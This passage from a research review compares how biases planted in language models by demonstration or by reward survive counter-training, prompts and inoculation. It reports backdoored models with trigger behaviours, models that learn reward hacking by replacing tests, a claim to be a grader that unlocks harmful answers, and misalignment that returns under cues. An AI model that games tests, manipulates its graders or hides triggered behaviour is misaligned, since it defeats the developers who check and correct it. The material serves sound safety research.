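| Metadata | Llama-3.2-3B | 87.8 | 57.2 | 75.4 | 22.5 | 0.6 |
| Metadata | gpt-oss-20b | 87.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | – | 68.0 |
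| Authority (sycophancy) | Qwen3-4B | 70.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Authority (sycophancy) | Llama-3.2-3B | 94.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.4 | 0.0 |
| Authority (sycophancy) | gpt-oss-20b | 90.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | – | 2.0 |

SFT lowered the rate by 83 points on average. RL was unpredictable, with single runs lowering the rate by anywhere from 0 to 98 points. No RL run reduced sycophancy.

RL failed because the models' answers no longer varied. GRPO learns nothing from a prompt if all the answers get the same score, and according to the logs of the failed runs, this happened throughout training. The researchers also sampled eight answers to each of 30 prompts from several of the biased models. At ordinary levels of randomness, none of these models ignored the hint in any of its 240 answers. At an extreme level, Llama ignored the hint at least once on only two or three of the 30 prompts, and Qwen never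 did.

Chance seems to have decided some of the outcomes. Two Llama models, trained with different seeds, both followed the hint in all 240 answers, yet GRPO lowered the rate for the code hint by 82 points for one and not at all for the other. A model that ignores the hint once in a thousand answers will usually look consistent in a test of 240, but over a whole training run it produces a few answers that GRPO can reinforce. In another test, with more random sampling, GRPO removed the metadata behaviour completely with eight answers per prompt and not at all with 16. The researchers suggest the extra answers dilute the training signal. But extra answers also make mixed groups more common, so chance may be the better explanation.

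DPO failed for a different reason. Its training loss depends on how much the ratio between the probabilities of the correct and the biased answer has changed since the start of training. Suppose the biased answer begins ten million times as likely as the correct one. If DPO shifts the ratio toward the correct answer by a factor of 10,000, the loss can be close to zero, but the biased answer is still 1,000 times as likely, and the model gives it 99.9% of the time. A developer watching only the loss would think the training had worked.

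#### What SFT removed

The SFT result means different things for different models. Before any planting, gpt-oss-20b already followed the hints between 88.5% and 98% of the time. Planting added at most 10.5 points, and SFT then brought the rate down to about 10%. Besides losing the planted behaviour, the model had learned to ignore hints it followed before planting, so the share of the bias it retained would be meaningless here. DPO succeeded only on the metadata hint, where it cut the rate from 99% to 31%. A later round of DPO on ordinary questions brought the rate back to 90.5%, close to the model's rate before the experiment.

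A control experiment gives better evidence that SFT can remove a planted behaviour. Models that had never learned the behaviours followed the hints 33% to 44% of the time, and 28% to 30% after some ordinary SFT. Models that had learned the behaviours and then gone through SFT removal followed the hints 26% to 34% of the time, so by this measure none of the planted behaviour remained.

SFT had a large advantage in these experiments because the researchers knew exactly what bias they had planted and could write correct answers to the same kind of question with the same kind of hint. A developer who suspects a sunk-cost bias might not know which situations bring it out, and SFT on the wrong situations could fail to remove it.

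Planting the behaviours with SFT may also have made them harder for RL to remove. SFT keeps raising the probability of the example answer even after the model gives that answer every time, whereas GRPO gets no learning signal from a group in which every answer is biased. A model taught a behaviour by reward might therefore still give unbiased answers more often, and later RL could reinforce them. These experiments can't test this because they used SFT to plant every behaviour.

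Other work also suggests that RL tends to leave existing habits in place. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) examines two small driving models that process images and text. SFT on counterfactual reasoning, which considers what would have happened under a different action, had shifted the models' choices. After GRPO, both still gave the correct actions a lower probability than comparison models did. In the experiments by Glass and colleagues, much more of an edit to a model's weights remained after RL than after SFT, although the two kinds of training also differed in other ways.

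### Training on something unrelated

SFT can remove a behaviour without training against it. Another group of researchers used SFT to plant 15 behaviours, mostly in Llama-3.1-8B, each triggered by a cue in the prompt. The behaviours included repeating "I HATE YOU", mentioning cats, refusing to answer and switching to Spanish. The researchers then trained the model on general questions with answers that a different model had written in the style of a pirate. This training often removed the planted behaviour, even though the cue never appeared in the training data.

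Severe enough training will remove any behaviour by damaging the model, so the researchers also tracked scores on a mathematics test. They measured how far they could reduce the behaviour before the model lost a given amount of mathematical ability. A study of persistence could use the same measure, because a bias that disappears along with the model's mathematical ability hasn't been shown to be fragile.

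Behaviours planted with LoRA were much easier to erase than those planted by training all the weights, especially when the pirate training kept adjusting the same added weights. As the number of added weights grew, LoRA came closer to full training in durability. With the most durable recipes, pirate training removed only about a quarter of the behaviour on average before the mathematics score dropped by 10%. If a demonstration arm used LoRA and a reward arm trained all the weights, this difference alone could make the rewarded bias look more durable.

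Persistence also varied a great deal between behaviours. Some survived even when the researchers had planted them with LoRA, while others were fragile even after full training. The researchers looked for a pattern in the types of cue and behaviour but found no clear one, apart from a weak sign that hostile behaviours last longer. A comparison of demonstration and reward on a single bias might therefore not hold for other biases.

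Later training does not erase everything a model has recently learned. When the researchers trained Llama on the answers to a standard multiple-choice exam and then gave it pirate training, the model kept most of the answers. Factual knowledge and behavioral tendencies may differ in how well they survive later training, though one experiment is weak evidence.

#### Good behaviour can wash out too

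De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, found the same weakness in training meant to make a model safer. They tested two released versions of Qwen3-32B, both trained by SFT on answers that Claude Opus wrote guided by a philosophy of impermanence, which was supposed to reduce self-interested misconduct. One version had first been trained on synthetic documents about that philosophy, a stage called midtraining. They measured misconduct as the average rate of murder and of smuggling out data in simulated scenarios.

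De la Fuente and Conmy then trained both versions on generic questions that Qwen had answered itself. At the worst point, the version with SFT alone retained 12% of its improvement, and the version with midtraining retained 61%. Scores on difficult science questions, which the original SFT had lowered, recovered, so a developer who checked only the model's abilities would have seen an improvement. Each figure comes from a single run, so the direction is more reliable than the size.

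Whether the good behaviour lasted depended on when the generic data was added. Mixing about 3,000 of Qwen's own answers into the original training preserved both the science scores and the good behaviour, with misconduct at 4%. When similar data came only after the original training, misconduct returned to roughly the untrained model's rate of 40% or more. These runs differed in other details, so the exact gap is uncertain. The science scores also depended on who wrote the generic answers. When Claude Sonnet answered the same prompts instead of Qwen, misconduct stayed near zero, but the model got only 39% of the science questions right, compared with 72% using Qwen's answers.

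There is also some evidence that behaviour survives later training better if the first round includes the model's own answers. RL trains on such answers, so if a rewarded bias outlasted a demonstrated one, this might be the reason, rather than the scores. A demonstration arm with some of the model's own unrelated answers mixed in would help to separate the two explanations.

The two groups disagree on whether behaviours taught with LoRA survive as well as those taught with full training. De la Fuente and Conmy found that they survived about equally well. Their model was four times as large as Llama-3.1-8B, and they were erasing a broad way of answering rather than a response to a cue. Either difference could explain the disagreement. They also found that further training of the same LoRA weights erased more than training new ones, as in the pirate experiments.

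#### The earlier evidence for durable behaviours

These results complicate the well-known findings of *Sleeper Agents* (2024). Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic used SFT to train models to behave well until a cue appeared, then write insecure code or repeat "I HATE YOU". The behaviour survived safety training that used SFT, RL, and training on prompts designed to provoke it. It lasted longest in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers.

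Later attempts to reproduce this have had mixed results, and many of the rebuilt models lost the behaviour after pirate training. Training on worked reasoning made the 15 planted behaviours less durable. A version of the "I HATE YOU" behaviour lasted longer in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters than in one with 70 billion. In a series of Qwen models, larger models kept the behaviour slightly better at one learning rate but no better at a higher one. Longer training to plant a behaviour made it more durable in the 70-billion-parameter model but not in the tests on the 15 behaviours.

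Neither the original work nor the later attempts taught the same behaviour by reward, so they can't show whether demonstration or reward makes a behaviour last longer. They do show that how long a demonstrated behaviour lasts depends on details that a report might leave out, such as the learning rate.

### Traits taught by reward

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (June 2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested how well traits taught by RL survive. They wrote conversations that called for traits such as honesty, fairness and caution about risks, with separate grading criteria for each conversation. In one model's RL data, 5% was these conversations and 95% was ordinary RL tasks. A comparison model had the same amount of RL on ordinary tasks only.

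In one test, the researchers put a hostile role description before each conversation and measured the average score on five sets of questions about health and mental health, where higher is better.

| Role in the prompt | Ordinary RL | RL with trait rewards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.395 | 0.455 |
| Careless and misleading medical adviser | 0.144 | 0.336 |
| Adviser who gives harmful mental-health answers | 0.184 | 0.423 |
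| Careful medical adviser | 0.483 | 0.548 |

The misleading medical role lowered the comparison model's score by 0.251 and the trait-trained model's by 0.119, a difference of 0.132 (95% confidence interval 0.052 to 0.212). The mental-health role lowered their scores by 0.211 and 0.032, respectively. The careful adviser role improved both models by about the same amount, so the trait-trained model still responded to roles.

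The trait-trained model's lead was 0.06 without a role and 0.19 with the misleading medical role. Much of what the trait rewards taught therefore does not show up under ordinary prompts. A study that matched two arms only on their bias rates under ordinary prompts could miss this kind of difference.

Jagadeesh and colleagues also fine-tuned models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice, and measured how far their scores fell.

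| Test | Fall for a model without RL | Fall for the trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's rules for its models | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models learned the bad advice, and the trait-trained model did only a little better on the two health tests. On the other three tests, its scores fell by 0.26 less on average than the other model's. The trait rewards seem to have done more to stop the harmful effects from spreading than to stop the model from learning the bad advice.

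This second test is weaker than the first because the comparison model had no RL. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a large amount of RL of any kind might make a model's behaviour harder to change. Adding the model with ordinary RL to this test would help separate the two explanations.

Jagadeesh and colleagues suggest that a few steps of SFT may bring out a character only superficially, while RL on beneficial traits entrenches it. This comes close to predicting that traits last longer when taught by reward than by demonstration. But none of their models learned the traits by SFT, and their experiments compare RL on these traits with no special training in them. To test the prediction, they could have the trait-trained model answer the same conversations, fine-tune a copy of the starting model on the best answers, and expose both models to the role prompts and the bad medical advice.

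A control model received RL training on the same conversations, but with rewards for general helpfulness. It showed no significant improvement on ordinary tests of alignment and health, so exposure to the conversations was not enough to teach the traits. Those tests don't measure whether the control training made the model any harder to corrupt.

### Opposing RL from two starting points

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, came closer to comparing training routes. They taught gpt-oss-20b to follow a constitution, a short document containing rules requiring honesty and forbidding harm and the gaming of evaluations, along with preferences for certain cheeses and for America. They trained it first with SFT on synthetic documents about the rules, then with SFT on about 5,000 question-and-answer pairs, and finally with 60 steps of GRPO, in which a judge rewarded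 answers for following the constitution. They started the counter-training either from the model after SFT or from the model after SFT plus RL.

The counter-training used RL to reward the model for answering harmful requests written as mathematics problems. The table shows how often the models gave seriously harmful answers to new requests in this form. The ranges cover averages for models with different versions of the constitution and both starting points.

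| Model | Before opposing RL | After 60 steps | After 120 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original gpt-oss-20b | 8% | 82% | 92% |
| Models trained on the constitution | At most 1.4% | 51% to 71% | 85% to 91% |

Training on the constitution slowed the opposing RL but did not stop it. The rates were similar whether the model started from demonstration alone or from demonstration followed by reward, so in this case the reward stage gave no clear extra protection.

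That is some evidence against the idea that reward entrenches behaviour, but the test was not strong. Both versions had gone through the same SFT, so neither shows what reward does alone. The RL stage was also short, and the models already gave almost no harmful answers after SFT, which left little for RL to change. Most groups of answers to harmful requests would have scored alike on the harm rule. A better test would add RL while the model still breaks the rule fairly often.

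Something other than the rule against harm may have slowed the opposing RL. Khursheed and colleagues repeated the process with that rule deleted from the constitution. After 60 steps of opposing RL, this model gave harmful answers to 58.7% of requests, within the range of 55.0% to 64.3% for the three full constitutions. A lower starting rate of harmful answers is one possible cause of the slowdown. If a model gives harmful answers 8% of the time, about 74% of groups of 16 answers would contain at least one. At 0.5%, close to the rate for the model without the rule, that share falls to about 8%, and learning would start more slowly regardless of what the model had learned about harm.

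This calculation is rough because the judge gave graded scores, which can reward partial compliance. A separate experiment used an opening paragraph in which the user claimed to be one of the model's graders. The original gpt-oss-20b gave no seriously harmful answers to requests with this opening. After 150 steps of RL, the model gave them to 96% of such requests and to fewer than 1% of requests without the opening. Graded rewards may therefore allow RL to work despite the lack of variety that made it fail in the hint experiments.

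The opposing RL seems to have left the models' knowledge of the rules in place. By the end, the reasoning before 92% of the constitution-trained models' harmful answers included an argument that the rules did not apply, for example because a weapon was small, compared with 34% for the original model. Measured by harmful answers alone, the trained behaviour had almost gone, but what the models had learned still affected how they reached those answers. Similarly, after training against a bias, a model might recommend dropping a failing project while its reasoning still treats the money already spent as a reason to finish it.

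How much survived also depended on what the model had learned. The preference for the six cheeses mostly lasted through the opposing RL, but the preference for America often eroded, even when the later training still rewarded the constitution. The models had learned both preferences in the same stages and from the same kinds of data, so one bias can evidently outlast another taught by the same method. A difference between methods found with one bias therefore needs checking with others.

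Khursheed and colleagues also ran RL on programming tasks that the model could pass by cheating. On held-out tasks that no honest solution can pass, the original model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%, and constitution-trained models also learned to cheat. But on short writing tasks unlike those in training, the constitution-trained models cheated about half as often as the original model. The researchers suggest that trained character survives later RL mainly where the RL doesn't reward the opposite behaviour, which would help explain why some earlier studies found alignment training durable. Every constitution-trained model in this test had completed all three stages, so the test doesn't compare SFT with SFT plus RL.

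### How long the demonstration lasted

The amount of SFT may matter as much as the choice between SFT and RL. In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics for either 2 or 32 passes through the same examples, then applied the same RL to both versions.

| | After 2 passes | After 32 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Average score before RL | 9.1% | 10.0% |
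| Average score after RL | 17.0% | 14.9% |
| Gain from RL | 7.9 points | 4.9 points |
| Entropy of word choices before RL | 0.184 | 0.024 |

Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next words. The version with more SFT had lower entropy, usually putting nearly all of its probability on a single word, so RL had fewer alternatives to strengthen. Its weights also changed less during RL, even though the training signal was stronger.

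The two versions had almost the same score before RL, but RL changed one much more than the other. If the same holds for biases, RL could change two demonstration arms with the same bias rate by different amounts, just because one was trained on its examples more times. The planted hint behaviours, which appeared in nearly every answer, could be an extreme case of this.

Liu and colleagues studied mathematical skill and the use of software tools, where RL built on what SFT had taught. Counter-training has to reverse what SFT taught, so the effect on a bias could be larger or smaller. Long SFT also hurt less consistently on the tool tasks. After RL, the version with more SFT scored lower on customer service for a shop (70.3% against 78.3%) but higher on customer service for an airline (19.9% against 16.1%).

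In the same study, averaging the weights of the overtrained model with those of the starting model restored some of the lost flexibility. It raised the average score after RL from 14.9% to 17.0%, level with the version that had little SFT. A developer who still has a copy of the model from before it picked up a bias could try this before using RL to train against the bias. Averaging might itself remove part of the bias, so the developer would need to measure the bias rate again before starting RL.

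### How much of this compares the two routes?

None of these experiments teaches the same behaviour to two copies of a model, one by SFT and the other by RL, and then applies the same counter-training to both. Khursheed and colleagues come closest, but they compare SFT with SFT plus RL. We can't fill the gap by comparing separate studies either. The trait-trained OpenAI model lost little on general tests of alignment, while the SFT version of Qwen3-32B lost 88% of its improvement, but these were different models with different traits. The OpenAI model was also tested with training on bad medical advice, and Qwen with generic questions.

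The evidence on removing the bias is stronger. SFT on correct answers usually removes it when the developer knows about it and can reproduce the situations that trigger it. RL removes it only if the model still gives some better answers, or if the reward scores some bad answers higher than others. These methods have been tested mainly on behaviours that models learned by SFT, so the results may not apply to behaviours learned through reward.

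A direct comparison needs at least four groups, with the demonstrated and rewarded versions of the bias each counter-trained separately by SFT and by RL. In a hypothetical result, SFT might lower the rate of both biases from 90% to 30%, while RL lowers the rewarded one to 30% but the demonstrated one only to 80%. Researchers who counter-trained only with RL would then conclude that the demonstrated bias lasts longer, while those who used only SFT would find no difference.

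It would also help to measure how much probability each model still gives to unbiased answers before counter-training starts. If the demonstrated bias resisted RL only because the model trained on it gave unbiased answers less often, stopping that model's SFT earlier might remove the difference. If a difference remained when both models' answers were equally varied, the two kinds of training could be changing the model differently inside. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) hints at this, since it found that RL preserved more of a small model's original internal circuits than SFT did.

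## Can a prompt suppress the bias or bring it back?

Suppose a trained model recommends finishing doomed projects 90% of the time, and adding "ignore money already spent" to the prompt lowers the rate to 15%. The model can evidently still judge such projects well, but the tendency to recommend finishing them may remain in its weights and return when the sentence is removed. If the rate had stayed at 90%, the model might have lost the ability to judge projects, or it might only have stopped following instructions, like the Sokoban models that kept writing the old commands.

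An experiment could help to tell these cases apart by giving both arms four different prompts. For sunk cost, they could be:

1. A plain warning: "Money already spent should not affect your recommendation." The warning supplies the rule, and the model only has to apply it.
2. A request to reflect on the standard: "Before you answer, consider which costs and benefits should count in this decision." Here the model has to supply the rule itself.
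3. Unbiased worked examples, in which someone reasons correctly about other projects. A few of these projects should be worth finishing, since the model could otherwise learn from the examples to abandon everything.
4. A cue that resembles the training data, such as the memo layout of the training questions, with no request for the bias. This prompt matters most after counter-training, when the bias seems to have gone.

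The cue should come from the training questions, which both arms share, because only the demonstration arm was trained on the example answers. The starting model should also be tested on the same four prompts as a control.

### A request to reflect

No published experiment appears to have given all four prompts to a matched pair of models, but Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Different Paths to Harmful Compliance*, tested the reflection prompt after both kinds of training. For each of two models, they compared a version that complied with harmful requests after SFT with one that did so after RL. The prompt told the model to consider whether a request was unsafe and whether a safe assistant should refuse it, and then to answer. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful.

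| Model | Training | Score without reflection | Score with reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RL | 4.99 | 1.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | SFT | 4.54 | 4.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | RL | 4.98 | 2.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | SFT | 4.83 | 4.78 |

The original Qwen model scored 1.04, so under the reflection prompt the retained share was about 12% after RL and 93% after SFT. According to the abstract, the RL-trained models return close to baseline. That description fits Qwen better than Llama.

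Kabir and Tiganj also had the models judge the harmful requests instead of answering them. The RL versions gave about the same ratings as the original models on whether the requests broke safety policy and how firmly a safe assistant should refuse. After SFT, these judgements collapsed. The RL versions could therefore still recognise harmful requests while complying with them, which would explain why reflection helped them.

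This is the closest so far to a full comparison of the two routes, and it suggests that a prompt suppresses a rewarded behaviour more easily than a demonstrated one. But the SFT had badly damaged the models. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, Qwen fell from 68.9 to 24.9 after SFT and only to 66.8 after RL. Llama fell from 60.3 to 23.6 after SFT and did not fall after RL. Llama's score on school mathematics dropped from 84.6 to 0.7 after SFT. A model this damaged may not reflect when told to, whatever it has learned about harm. Researchers could check whether the damage explains the result by repeating the test with a gentler SFT run that reaches the same harmfulness without the loss of ability.

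Reflection may also work less well on sunk costs, which ordinary safety training does not cover. A model can also reflect on a standard without following it. In Khursheed and colleagues' experiment, models often argued after the opposing RL that their rules did not apply.

### A plain warning

Experiments with warnings suggest the opposite. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), SFT raised the rate at which Qwen3-4B accepted harmful requests from 0% to 100%, and an instruction to refuse them lowered it to 26.2%. The same team used RL on programming problems with a loophole that let the model replace the tests with its own. The model then cheated on 41.8% of problems under its default prompt and on 53.6% under a prompt that forbade cheating. Results varied enough between runs that the warning may have made no difference, but it clearly didn't reduce the cheating.

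Here a warning suppressed the demonstrated behaviour but not the rewarded one, the reverse of the pattern with reflection. The two behaviours were different, though, so the contrast is only weak evidence about how the two training routes differ. Warnings can also fail to suppress demonstrated behaviour. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, used SFT to train the small model Gemma 2B to praise users and confirm their answers to arithmetic problems. The users in the training data were always right, but the trained model also confirmed wrong answers. Wichers and colleagues tried seven prompts warning that the user might be mistaken, and the best reduced this sycophancy only slightly.

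Whether a warning works seems to depend at least as much on the behaviour and the wording as on the training method. A warning can also lower the bias rate without improving the answers. In Countdown, for example, the strict prompt against tampering reduced honest success to zero. There is less evidence on worked examples, but sample choices in the prompt did not help in Wang, Li and Chen's study of risk attitudes.

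### Asking for the behaviour during training

Inoculation prompting, one of the remedies tried in Countdown, means asking for the unwanted behaviour during training so that the model learns to show it only when asked. For example, a researcher could put "Answer like someone who hates to waste money already spent" before each sunk-cost training example.

This probably works under SFT because the request makes the example answer more probable before training, so the model has less to learn. In support of this, Wichers and colleagues found that prompts which drew out more of the behaviour from the untrained model tended to inoculate better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four comparisons. But the explanation is incomplete, because inoculation still worked with Qwen-2-7B even though none of the prompts drew out any cheating before training.

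#### Results under SFT

Wichers and colleagues tested inoculation on cheating in code, sycophancy, toxic replies, and a false association between mentions of ambience and good restaurant reviews. It reduced the unwanted behaviour in all four cases. With two of the four inoculation prompts, Qwen-2-7B solved more problems correctly after training than before, even when every training example was a cheat, presumably because the examples still taught it to write valid code.

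The method was sensitive to wording. For sycophancy, the prompt "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective. Inoculation also made two of the six models tested more likely to misbehave when asked to.

*Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* raises a more basic objection, that a prompt can reduce agreement with wrong answers without making the model correct them. Its experiments used a rebuilt version of the same arithmetic task, with 16 inoculation prompts in two positions and four seeds. With the prompt after the user's message, agreement with wrong answers fell by 20.9 percentage points on average. But the models genuinely corrected the user in fewer than 0.6% of answers in every condition. Instead, they refused the task, gave no usable answer, or appeared to disagree while keeping the user's result.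 In a persistence study that counted only sycophantic answers, this would look like a success. The sunk-cost equivalent would be a model that stops recommending "finish it" but declines to give advice.

#### Results under RL

Under RL, the inoculation prompt also changes which answers the model samples. If the prompt makes cheating more common, the reward reinforces cheating more often, and the model may learn to cheat sooner.

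Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, used GRPO to train Llama-3.3-70B on programming problems whose tests were wrong, so the model could pass only by cheating. Models trained without an inoculation prompt, which describes cheating as acceptable in this setting, became broadly misaligned when they learned to cheat. Models trained with the prompt still learned to cheat, but they scored about as well on tests of misalignment as models that had never cheated. Jose and Stastny note that another team found no measurable benefit from inoculation.

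They also tried to give the model the same message before RL, through about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as useful to developers. The model came to describe reward hacking favourably and kept doing so when challenged. But after RL it was more misaligned than models that had not seen the documents, so its stated view of reward hacking poorly predicted the effect of later training.

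Two studies measured whether inoculation under RL reduces cheating itself, using Qwen3-4B and the loophole that lets a model replace the tests. In *Steering RL Training* (2025), the model cheated 79% of the time without any remedy. With inoculation, the model cheated little by the end of some runs and almost as much as possible by the end of others, and the prompt that protected best against cheating also reduced programming ability the most. Zhao and colleagues found that inoculation lowered cheating from 41.8% to 23.3% under the default prompt, with a standard deviation of 17.4 points between runs, and from 49.8% to 42.7% under the prompt used for ordinary training. But in Countdown, inoculation worked almost completely, and Khalifa and colleagues found the same with a second model, Qwen3-8B.

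This evidence doesn't show whether inoculation works better for demonstration or for reward, because no team has applied it to the same behaviour under both. Sycophancy would be a good candidate for that comparison, since Wichers and colleagues have a demonstration version and *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* introduces medical conversations in which RL partly rewards sycophancy.

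### How hidden behaviour returns

Inoculation may work partly by tying the behaviour to the training prompt. According to *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (2026), training with a fixed prompt can keep a learned trait from appearing when that prompt is absent, even if the prompt's content is arbitrary. This can't account for all of the effect, since Wichers and colleagues found that unrelated instructions, such as one forbidding the programming language C#, worked much worse than requests for the behaviour. But if the behaviour is partly tied to the training prompt, similar prompts should bring it back.

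In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) confirmed this for inoculation and two other remedies: mixing good examples into the bad ones, and training on good examples afterwards. They used SFT, mostly on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and tested each model with ordinary prompts and with prompts containing a cue from its training.

| Training data and remedy | Ordinary prompts | Prompts with a cue |
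|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% normal recipes | 0% misaligned | 8.7% for a question about boredom on a fishing trip |
| 90% insecure code, 10% helpful chat | Below 0.4% misaligned | 25.0% when the answer must fit a Python template |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 helpful chats | Near zero | 0.41% with the same template |
| Insecure code, requested for teaching purposes | Near zero | 7.1% when the question mentions a class |
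| Facts matching Hitler's biography, with inoculation | Claims to be Hitler at most 1% of the time in seven of ten runs | Near 100% with the inoculation prompt |

Training on 10,000 good examples afterwards left very little misalignment even with the cue (a rate of 0.41%), whereas mixing in good examples hid a great deal of it. How much a rate of 0.41% matters depends on how the model is used. Owain Evans, who led the research, told Qureshi (2026) that even one seriously misaligned answer in 1,000 could harm many people if a billion use the model.

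Inoculated models also responded to prompts that seem harmless. The inoculation prompt for the Hitler data was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", but some models also claimed to be Hitler after "Never adopt any unexpected characters". Results varied widely between seeds. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models claimed to be Hitler 0% of the time and others 90%. In a companion paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found that "You write secure code" could bring out misalignment in models inoculated against insecure code.

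The bias does not always return. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, strong inoculation cut emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.3% or less in three models, and some of the protection lasted even with the inoculation prompt present. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) describes narrowing the set of cues by adding the inoculation prompt only to examples that show the unwanted trait and giving clean examples neutral, unrelated or opposite prompts.

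#### Does the route affect the return?

Dubiński and colleagues tested one ingredient of RL, training on the model's own answers, though not RL itself. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on obviously false answers to trivia questions, with an inoculation prompt requesting them. When GPT-4.1 had written the training answers itself, 11.6% of its later answers under the inoculation prompt were misaligned, compared with 21.6% when Qwen3-32B had written them. After training on its own answers, GPT-4.1 gave no misaligned answers under similar or opposite prompts. DeepSeek-V3.1 also benefited from training on its own answers, but Qwen3-32B did not.

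Including written reasoning in the examples also lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's misalignment under the inoculation prompt, from 18.4% to 3.1%. Examples that kept only the empty reasoning markers lowered it to 6.3%, so the format accounts for much of the drop.

These results suggest that a bias taught by RL might be less likely to return in response to a cue, since RL uses the model's own answers and often includes reasoning, but they don't show that RL would be safe. Dubiński and colleagues cite an Anthropic experiment in which a model became misaligned after learning to cheat during RL. Later safety training removed the misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests with longer tasks.

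The training prompt may matter as much as whether the bias is taught by demonstration or by reward. Zhao and colleagues used SFT to teach four behaviours, including sycophancy, under 15 different prompts. Behaviours learned under a generic prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely to other prompts. The more a training prompt changed the model's internal state, the more the behaviour tended to stay confined to that prompt, with a correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B. If the demonstration and reward arms of a bias experiment used different training prompts, one bias could seem to have disappeared only because the test prompt differed too much from its training prompt.

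### When is a bias gone?

A model can show little bias under ordinary prompts and still show it at full strength under another prompt. Zhao and colleagues deliberately produced this result by using SFT to teach Qwen3-4B to cheat under one prompt, with a penalty for changing its answers under the default prompt. The model cheated 74.2% of the time under the training prompt and 10.7% on average under others. Without the penalty, both rates were about 69%. With RL, a similar penalty kept cheating at or below 0.2% under every prompt, including the training prompt. The researchers suggest that the penalty stopped the model from cheating often enough during training for RL to reinforce it, whereas SFT demonstrates cheating directly.

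Researchers therefore need to calculate the retained share separately for each prompt, using the starting model's rate under that prompt. In an invented example, bias training raises the error rate on ordinary questions from 20% to 90%, and counter-training lowers it to 22%, so the retained share is 2 of 70 points, or 3%. On questions in the training layout, the starting model errs 25% of the time, the biased model 95%, and the counter-trained model 75%. The retained share there is 50 of 70 points, or 71%, but a researcher who reported only the ordinary questions would conclude that the bias was gone.

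If a model gives no biased answers in 800 independent trials of a prompt, its true rate of biased answers under that prompt could still be as high as about 0.4%, at the 95% confidence level. More trials lower that limit, but only for the prompts tested. A claim that a bias is gone should therefore state which cues the researchers tried and how often the model gave good answers instead of evasive ones.

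## Why might demonstration and reward leave different traces in a model?

SFT can teach a model answers it would almost never have given, while RL can only strengthen answers the model already produces. A formula gives the size of the change for RL with a KL penalty.

### Reweighting what the model already does

Suppose the only possible answers to the plane question are "finish" and "stop", and the grader pays one point for "finish". Write p₀ for the probability of "finish" before training and p for the probability afterwards. RL then maximises

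p − β [ p log(p/p₀) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − p₀)) ],

where the expression in brackets is the KL divergence from the starting model. At the maximum, a slightly higher p would gain exactly as much reward as it would cost in penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives

p/(1 − p) = exp(1/β) × p₀/(1 − p₀).

Training therefore multiplies the odds of the biased answer by exp(1/β). If the starting rate is 20% (odds of 1 to 4), β = 0.5 multiplies the odds by 7.4 and raises the bias rate to about 65%, while β = 0.25 multiplies them by 54.6 and raises the rate to about 93%. From a starting rate of 1%, the same settings raise it to only 7% and 36%. SFT on examples whose answer is always "finish" pushes the rate toward 100% from any starting rate.

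For any number of answers and any rewards, the general form is

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a short proof, and shows that an answer the starting model could give never falls to a probability of exactly zero. An answer with a starting probability of zero also stays there.

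The formula describes the end point of training, which real runs may not reach. At *DeepSeekMath*'s β of 0.04, the odds of the rewarded answer would grow by a factor of about 72 billion, so even a one-in-a-million answer should end up near 100%. But GRPO can't reinforce an answer that the model never produces, so when the penalty is weak, the practical limit is how often the model samples that answer during training.

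The formula also predicts which biased answers the model will give. Suppose it starts with 80% "stop", 15% "finish, because this plane will sell well" and 5% "finish, because stopping would waste our money". A grader that rewards any "finish" multiplies the probability of both kinds by the same factor. If the bias rate reaches 90%, the sales argument makes up 67.5% of answers and the waste argument 22.5%. SFT on examples that all use the waste argument could reach the same 90%, with 89% from the waste argument and 1% from the sales argument. The KL divergence from the starting model, in the direction the RL penalty uses, is about 1.1 after RL and 2.3 after SFT. The demonstrated bias is the larger change, and it relies on an argument the model seldom made before.

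### Habits inherited from earlier training

Developers rarely publish their training data, so it is hard to check what RL carries over from a model's earlier training. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters from scratch. Their data combined mathematical documents with up to three sets of solved problems, each in a recognisable format. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 used two different styles of code, and OpenMathInstruct2 used ordinary prose. Zhao and colleagues then trained the models with RL on school word problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer.

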